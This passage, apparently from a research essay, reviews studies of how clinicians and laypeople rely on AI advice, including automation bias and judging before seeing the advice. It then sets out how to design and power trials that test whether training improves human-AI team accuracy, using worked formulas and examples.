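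Experience again seems to protect people from an AI's errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which explanations from an LLM improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the LLM was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the LLM was wrong, and those with more clinical experience were better at resisting its errors. A hospital that lets trainees rely on an AI before they have that experience may keep them from developing the skill to resist its errors later.

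Supervision might help trainees build that skill while they use AI. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares Teng and colleagues' trial with a 12-month study of 372 senior students who used AI under experienced clinicians. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported better AI literacy, and those who reported better AI literacy tended to score higher on critical thinking. But the students rated themselves, and the study didn't randomly assign them to use the AI more or less. Self-ratings are weak evidence, because bad explanations raised confidence as much as good ones in one trial.

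Judging before seeing the AI's advice is a simpler safeguard. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment with trainee teachers. Participants who saw misleading advice before judging had 42% lower odds of a right answer than participants without AI. Those who judged first and then saw the same advice did about as well as those without AI, though they also had the benefit of a second look.

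### What people need to see to learn when the AI errs

Recording a first answer also helps people learn when to override an AI, which requires comparing their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer on the same case.

*AI, Take the Wheel* describes a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI systems as partners for a game. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw both systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. At least one of the two AIs was right in 78% of cases, so the teams did better than someone who always picked the right AI answer whenever there was one.

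Teams also improved as the tournament went on. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later. Wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18%. Learning about the AIs' errors may not explain all of this improvement, since the topics changed between rounds and teams could pick better partners after seeing them play. No comparison group played without learning the results.

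Players were still slow to learn when to stop an AI from answering another type of question on its own. They stopped it later than they should have 73% of the time, often after it had already lost them points. Agreement also misled players. When one AI shared their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

In a clinic, agreement with the AI is often the only immediate feedback a doctor gets. It can even help a novice. Students in a study by He and colleagues apparently learned to diagnose from the AI's labels, most of which were right. But people can't learn to spot the AI's errors from its labels, because a wrong label looks like a right one. This may be why students from the AI workshop accepted more of the AI's correct answers but rejected no more of its wrong ones.

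People usually learn the correct answer late, if at all. For the lung scans, He and colleagues confirmed cancers by examining tissue after surgery, and counted a nodule as harmless only if it had not changed significantly in three years. A radiologist who waited that long for feedback would have forgotten the case, and the hospital might have replaced the AI by then.

Doctors also get less feedback on an AI's misses than on its false alarms. An alert leads to further tests, so doctors soon find out about many of the false alarms. If the AI and the doctor both clear a patient who has cancer, nobody orders a test, and the patient may turn up years later at another hospital. Doctors can therefore learn to distrust the AI's alerts while continuing to trust it when it raises no alert, even if its misses do more harm. Similarly, a doctor who overlooks an adenoma during a colonoscopy sees no sign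 of the mistake that day.

Errors of any one kind are also rare. Suppose 2% of patients have a certain unusual anatomy, and an AI fails on 30% of their scans. In 1,000 scans, the AI makes six such errors. If the radiologist learns the truth in one case out of ten, it will take about 17,000 scans, or more than a year's work at 50 scans a day, to find out about ten of these errors. The radiologist would also have to notice what those ten patients had in common.

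Quick feedback doesn't guarantee learning, as the fact-checkers' results showed, but a hospital can at least shorten the wait for it. It could use old scans with confirmed outcomes to show a radiologist those ten errors in an afternoon, along with the 23 or so scans of the same anatomy that the AI got right.

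## Studies that would test whether training improves team performance

To learn whether an afternoon with an AI's past errors makes radiologists better at using it, researchers need a comparison group that spends the afternoon on something else, which the trials in Pakistan lacked. The basic experiment randomly assigns clinicians to the training or to a control course of equal length, and also to work with the AI or without it. All four groups then judge the same new cases, and the researchers score the AI's own answers on those cases. Two comparisons matter most:

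effect on the team = accuracy of trained people with the AI − accuracy of untrained people with the AI

effect on ordinary skill = accuracy of trained people without the AI − accuracy of untrained people without the AI

The control course should include the same practice cases and correct answers but teach nothing about the AI. If the control group heard a lecture instead, practice alone could explain a difference between the groups.

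### Better readers or better users of the AI?

Subtracting the second effect from the first can give a misleading measure of improvement in using the AI, as the accuracy formula shows. The table uses the radiologist from the earlier worked example, who is right 80% of the time alone, has a trust weight of 0.285 and works with an AI that is right 85% of the time.

| What the course changes | Without the AI | With the AI |
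|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control course) | 80% | 84.7% |
| Trust weight rises to 1 | 80% | 87.4% |
| Skill, using evidence the AI lacks | 83% | 86.8% |
| Skill, using evidence the AI already has | 83% | 85.7% |

In the last two rows, the radiologist gains 3 points alone but only 2.1 or 1.0 with the AI. Subtracting the solo gain from the gain with the AI gives a negative number, as if the course had made the radiologist worse at using the AI, although the trust weight never changed.

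Kong and colleagues used a better method to study why ChatBench workers gained 8 points more from GPT-4o than from Llama. They sorted the answers into four cells by whether the worker's first answer and the AI's answer were right. Then they assumed that, within each cell, workers behaved the same way with both AIs, and let only the sizes of the cells differ. This reproduced about 93% of the difference, so workers had apparently reacted to the two AIs in much the same way.

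The same method can split the effect of a course. In this invented example, the middle columns show how many of every 100 cases fall in each cell, and the last two show the share with a correct final answer.

| First answer | AI | Cases, control | Cases, trained | Final answer right, control | Final answer right, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68 | 70 | 100% | 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 13 | 90% | 90% |
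| Wrong | Right | 17 | 15 | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The control team gets 89.0 cases right and the trained team 93.7. If the trained people reacted to the AI as the control group does, they would get 90.7 right. Of the 4.7-point gain, 1.7 points come from better first answers and 3.0 from accepting more of the AI's correct advice.

This split is less reliable than the total effect, because only the total effect comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. Training also changes which first answers are wrong, and those that remain wrong may be the hardest cases.

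### The stricter test

A course can help the team and still be a poor investment if the hospital could do better by automating. The trained team should therefore also pass this test:

trained team's accuracy > the larger of the AI's accuracy and the accuracy of selective automation

In the fact-checking experiment, people who decided every case with the AI's advice scored 1 point below the AI alone and 2.6 points below selective automation. A course that added 2 points would have put the team ahead of the AI but not ahead of selective automation. Training might also help people with the cases that selective automation leaves to them, so researchers should test selective automation with both trained and untrained staff. They should set the line between the AI's cases and people's cases using one set of cases and score it on another, because a line fitted to the test cases would look better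 than it is.

To compare a team with its AI on the same yes-or-no cases, researchers only need the cases where one was right and the other wrong. If the two are equally accurate, each such case is equally likely to favor either one. On ChatBench's multiple-choice questions, Kong and colleagues counted 51 cases that workers with GPT-4o got right and GPT-4o got wrong, and 89 where the reverse was true. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. With Llama the counts were 74 and 66, a difference that could easily be chance. This calculation treats answers as independent, but each worker gave several, so a training trial should allow for possible correlation between answers from the same worker.

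Some decisions have no single right answer to score the AI against. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) addresses this by looking at decisions by unaided clinicians that happened to match the AI's advice. It uses the quality of those decisions to estimate how well someone who always followed the AI would do.

### What to record

Many experiments already use the *judge-advisor system*, the protocol in which the human judges first. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. A training trial needs the following data on each case:

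- **The first judgment and the final one**, both as probabilities. Together with the AI's output and the truth, these are enough to estimate capability, overlap, overlap awareness and trust weight.
- **The AI's output**, even when the clinician cannot see it. The software can run silently in the groups without AI.
- **Confidence in the first judgment**, so that researchers can test whether a lesson on self-knowledge changed it before advice had any influence.
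- **Time and effort.** The plan for the fact-checking experiment, by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, included the time spent on each statement, clicks on a search link and any use of outside sources. In radiology, eye tracking can show more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked less often and more briefly when the AI had missed a cancer.

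### Two AIs for the same people

A course might raise people's trust in the AI, teach them to allow for shared evidence, or both. Kong and colleagues show how to tell these apart by pairing the same people with two AIs that overlap with them to different degrees. The algebra is simplest when both AIs are as capable as the people. The weight people give an AI's evidence is then

weight on the AI = *β* / (1 + *αλ*)

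where *β* is the trust weight, *α* is awareness of overlap and *λ* is the overlap. Dividing the weight on the first AI by the weight on the second removes *β*:

ratio of the weights = (1 + *αλ*₂) / (1 + *αλ*₁)

Suppose the overlap is 0.2 with the first AI and 0.6 with the second. People who ignore overlap give both AIs the same weight, so the ratio of the first AI's weight to the second's is 1. For people who allow for overlap fully, the ratio is 1.6/1.2, or 1.33. If regressing final judgments on both sources gives weights of 0.50 and 0.375, the ratio is 1.33, so awareness of overlap is complete and the trust weight is 0.50 × 1.2 = 0.6. If another group's weights after training are 0.80 and 0.60, the ratio is the same but the trust weight is 0.96, so the course has changed only trust.

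Each person has to give their judgments as probabilities, because yes-or-no answers show only the ratio of the AI's weight to the person's own. In this example, that ratio equals the trust weight regardless of what the person knows about overlap.

The two AIs must also differ enough in how much they overlap with the person. The overlaps estimated directly on ChatBench were 0.07 and 0.13. At equal capability, even full awareness would then produce a ratio of only 1.06, which helps explain why the estimate of awareness is imprecise. ChatBench also gave each worker only one AI, so it compared different groups of workers. A trial could instead give each clinician both AIs in random order. One AI might use only the scan while the other also uses the clinical history that the clinician has read, as long as the two are about equally accurate.

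### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

Most of these calculations require people to make a first judgment before seeing the AI's output, but this step may protect them in the same way that training does. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* lists both an unaided first reading and lessons on common AI failures among the features of a safer workflow. If untrained clinicians in a trial must record a first judgment, they already have part of that protection, so the trial could understate what a course would achieve in a clinic where the alert appears at once.

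Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), who introduced the data in *ChatBench*, had the same worry. They randomly assigned workers to answer before using the AI or to go straight to it. GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by 25 points, a wider gap than in the subset that Kong and colleagues analysed. The gap between teams using the two models was 9 points when workers went straight to the AI and 5 when they answered first. People who answer first may rely less on the AI, which would narrow the gap, but these two figures can't establish that.

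*Who Goes First?* (2022) directly compared two orders in radiology, human first and AI first, by splitting 19 radiologists between them. The groups were so small that one or two unusual radiologists could decide the result. Instructions alone may also not be enough to make physicians answer before they see the AI's output. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 6 of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the procedure. Software that hides the AI's output until the physician has answered would prevent this.

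A training trial can randomise the request to answer before seeing the AI's output, so that half of the people with AI answer first and half do not. If training helps both halves equally, the request did little to distort the measured benefit of training. The sepsis researchers used a lighter method, withholding the AI on one randomly selected case per clinician. This shows how well a group does unaided, but it doesn't provide a first answer for each aided case. People who have just been using the AI may also search less carefully on the unaided case than people who never had it.

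### Which errors to put in the test

If an AI is wrong on 5% of cases, a test with 60 cases contains about three errors, too few to tell whether someone can spot them. Researchers therefore often add more AI errors. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of 60 mammograms that included 14 with a false-negative AI result and 14 with a false-positive one.

Such a test can favour the wrong course. In the following example, trained people are better at catching errors but also reject more good advice.

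| | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI is right | 97% | 95% |
| Right when the AI is wrong | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the AI errs on half the cases | 68.5% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy if the AI errs on 5% of cases | 94.2% | 93.3% |

The course improves performance by 9 points in the enriched test but lowers it by almost 1 point in the clinic. Trained people are better at telling right advice from wrong, with a *d*′ of 1.9 compared with 1.6, but they override too readily for a tool that seldom errs. A test with few errors has the opposite weakness, because people can score higher simply by accepting more advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* improved this way, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

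A trial can use two blocks of cases, one with AI errors at the real rate to measure the team's accuracy, and one with many more errors to measure *d*′. The realistic block should come first, since seeing many errors may make people suspicious for the rest of the test.

Natural errors suit the first block because they occur where the AI actually fails, often on cases that people also find hard. Planted errors let researchers choose the kind and number, which is useful for studying rare failures, such as a cancer the AI fails to mark, but they can be too easy to spot. If a course works only on planted errors, it has probably taught people to recognise signs that an error was planted.

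### Delays and updates

A test on the day of the course measures only what people remember in the short term. A second test three months later would show what lasts, but some people will not return for it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants were to label images with and without AI in two sessions 28 days apart, and 51 of the 68 came to both. The researchers detected no carryover between sessions, though a study of that size could miss a modest effect. Researchers who expect the same dropout have to enrol a third more people than they need for the second test. They also have to check whether more people leave one group than the other, since the least confident trainees may be the ones who stay away.

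AI access can switch on and off between sessions, but nobody can untrain a clinician, so training has to differ between people.

In the delayed session, researchers could also give a random half of each group a new version of the AI, to see which lessons still apply after an update.

Meanwhile, untrained people learn on the job. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that capture such changes. Suppose that after six months, clinicians who have never had the AI are right on 78% of cases, those who get it for the first time that day on 76%, those who have had it throughout on 82%, and those who have just lost it on 75%.

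- The *immediate effect* compares first use with no use: 76 − 78 = −2 points.
- The *habituation effect* compares long use with first use: 82 − 76 = +6 points.
- The *global effect* is their sum, +4 points.
- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it: 75 − 78 = −3 points, a loss of skill.

Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic practice with an AI before people use it on actual cases if the AI harms decisions at first and helps later. Such training might only speed up learning that would have happened anyway. If so, trained clinicians would do better than untrained ones in the first week but no better by month six, and a trial that stopped after a week would exaggerate the benefit.

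Measuring all four effects requires a *stepped double wedge* design, in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. A trial with five periods needs ten groups. Many trials instead switch the AI on or off at random for each case. This biases the result if people's behaviour changes as they use the AI, because everyone in the trial becomes partly used to it. In Wang and Baiocchi's review of 274 randomised trials, only 51 dealt with changing behaviour.

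### How many clinicians?

Suppose untrained people with the AI are right on 77% of cases, like the knee radiologists, and a course is worth having if it raises this to 80%. Researchers usually want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.77 × 0.23 + 0.80 × 0.20] / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

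Decisions by the same clinician are not independent, because some clinicians are better than others. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from such differences. A value of 0.05 sounds small, but here it means that clinicians' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If each clinician makes 60 decisions, the sample must grow by a factor of

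1 + (60 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.95

That makes about 11,600 decisions, or roughly 190 clinicians in each group. Longer tests would help little, because each group would need about 150 clinicians even if each clinician judged unlimited cases.

These figures cover only the two groups with AI. Testing whether training has a different effect on clinicians who use the AI than on those who don't takes about 390 clinicians in each of four groups, more than 1,500 in all, to detect a 3-point difference. If each clinician reads half of the cases with the AI and half without, general differences in ability cancel out, and about 370 clinicians in total could be enough. This saving shrinks if clinicians vary a lot in how much the AI helps them.

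The cases are a sample too. If every clinician reads the same 60 scans, the result may depend on a few unusual scans, however many clinicians take part. Researchers can draw different sets of cases from a large pool for different clinicians and, as Agarwal and colleagues planned, account for variation among both clinicians and cases in the analysis.

Few existing trials are large enough to detect a 3-point gain.

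| Study | Planned or actual sample | What researchers varied | Difference the study could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* | 18 readers, 500 X-rays | AI or no AI for finding fractures | 10% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | Whether the AI or the physician went first | 10 points |
| Second round of the fact-checking experiment | 2,000 members of the public | How people and the AI shared the work | 1.4 points |
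| Training trial in the example | About 380 clinicians, 60 cases each | Training or a control course, all with AI | 3 points |

According to its analysis plan, the fracture study aimed for 85% power instead of 80%. With 70 clinicians and 60 cases each, the training trial could detect only gains of about 7 points or more. Trials as small as those in Pakistan would be useful only for testing courses with large effects.

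### A trial in routine care

To test whether training benefits patients, which a laboratory test can't show, a trial could randomly assign whole hospitals to train their radiologists now or a year later, while all of them use the same AI. If individual radiologists were assigned instead, those who were trained could pass the lessons on to untrained colleagues. Assigning hospitals requires a larger trial, though, because patients and working habits differ between hospitals.

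A natural outcome to measure in breast screening is the number of cancers that appear between appointments, some of which the readers missed. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that women in the Swedish MASAI trial whose scans had AI support had 12% fewer aggressive cancers between appointments over two years. That trial tested the AI itself. If training produced a further 12% reduction, from an assumed 2 cancers per 1,000 women to 1.76, a trial would need about half a million women in each group to detect it, before allowing for differences between hospitals.

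Patient outcomes are therefore better as a check for serious harm than as the main measure of a course. The main measure could be the accuracy of decisions in a sample of cases that experts review. A hospital might audit every case where the radiologist and the AI disagree, plus a random 2% of those where they agree. Each audited agreement then represents 50 cases. If the audit covers 194 of 9,700 agreements and finds two errors, the estimated total among all agreements is 100, but the true number could plausibly lie between about 12 and 360 because the estimate rests on only two errors. Measuring shared errors therefore requires a much larger audit than their share of the workload suggests. Without auditing agreements, the trial would count only errors in cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed.

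Experts also need a way to find the correct answer that doesn't depend on who flagged the problem. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a method used at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinic, who saw and treated the same patients, then judged the plans without knowing which had used the LLM. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a second standard. Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and said they liked the advice, but neither fact shows that care improved. A training trial could use the same assessments to compare trained and untrained workers.

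For some patients, nobody will ever find out whether the decision was correct. The researchers should report how many such patients are in each group, and how much the trial's result would change if most of these decisions in one group were wrong.

### Registered studies

The planned trial with rural physicians in China is the closest of these studies to the basic experiment. The registry entry that Tundra Space reproduces does not specify whether the trial randomizes training and LLM access separately, so it may measure only their combined effect. The entry gave September 2026 as the completion date, but in July the trial had not started recruiting.

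Rønning's *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026), a Norwegian experiment, tests whether good experiences with an AI make people easier to mislead. One group of managers received helpful AI advice on two business cases, while another group worked alone. Both groups then received misleading advice to finish a failing project because the company had already spent $90 million on it. If the first group follows that advice more often, courses that show only an AI's successes may be risky. Data collection is complete, but 102 eligible managers took part instead of the planned 200, and the main result comes from only one case.

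Other registered studies show how to test people outside medicine. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) has managers in human resources and finance look for planted errors in documents. All see the same drafts, but some believe they were written by an AI tool, some by a human employee and some by an "AI employee". With an expected 790 managers, the study could show whether people are more lenient towards a machine or miss errors from any source. *AI, Belief Calibration, and Human Decision-Making* (He and Xiahou, 2025) varies the real-time information and personal feedback that taxi drivers in a Chinese city receive. Such feedback might change people's calibration, which the earlier studies only measured.

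### What each model predicts

Researchers disagree about whether training should focus on accepting bad AI advice or rejecting good advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) contrasts evidence that AI-literacy training leaves some automation bias in place with studies of second opinions, where rejecting good advice was the more common and more harmful problem. A trial could compare the two approaches by having one group practise catching the AI's errors and another practise recognising when it is right. Team performance should improve more in the group whose training targets the mistake that does more harm overall.

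A trial could prove the predictions below wrong, because they concern how people behave and what results from it. This isn't true of the parts of the models that are arithmetic, such as the link between correctly overriding the AI and outperforming it.

| Model | What training should change | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that vary by type of case (Donahue and colleagues) | People follow the AI more where it is better and less where it is worse, and the team gains | People sort the types correctly, but the team's accuracy does not rise |
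| Value and penalty (Amin and colleagues) | Lessons on using the AI help most where people fall furthest short of an ideal user | The largest gains come where people already used the AI almost ideally |
| Trust and overlap (Kong and colleagues) | Raising a low trust weight helps more with a strong AI than with a weak one | Trust weights rise towards 1 with a strong AI, but accuracy stays the same |
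| Human correction (Campagner and colleagues) | Practice with AI errors increases the share of overrides that are right | People override more often, but no larger share of their overrides is right |
| Signal detection | Practice with AI errors raises *d*′ | People reject more wrong advice and more right advice, and *d*′ does not change |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | People whose confidence becomes more informative keep more right answers and give up more wrong ones | Confidence becomes more informative, but choices in disagreements do not improve |
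| Selective automation based on *V*(*x*) (Agarwal and colleagues) | *V*(*x*) rises where the AI is unsure, and it predicts how trained people do when they receive only those cases | Trained people do much better or worse on those cases than their *V*(*x*) predicts |
| Learning through use (Wang and Baiocchi) | If training only speeds up learning on the job, trained people lead at first and the others catch up | The lead of the trained group is as large after six months as in the first week |
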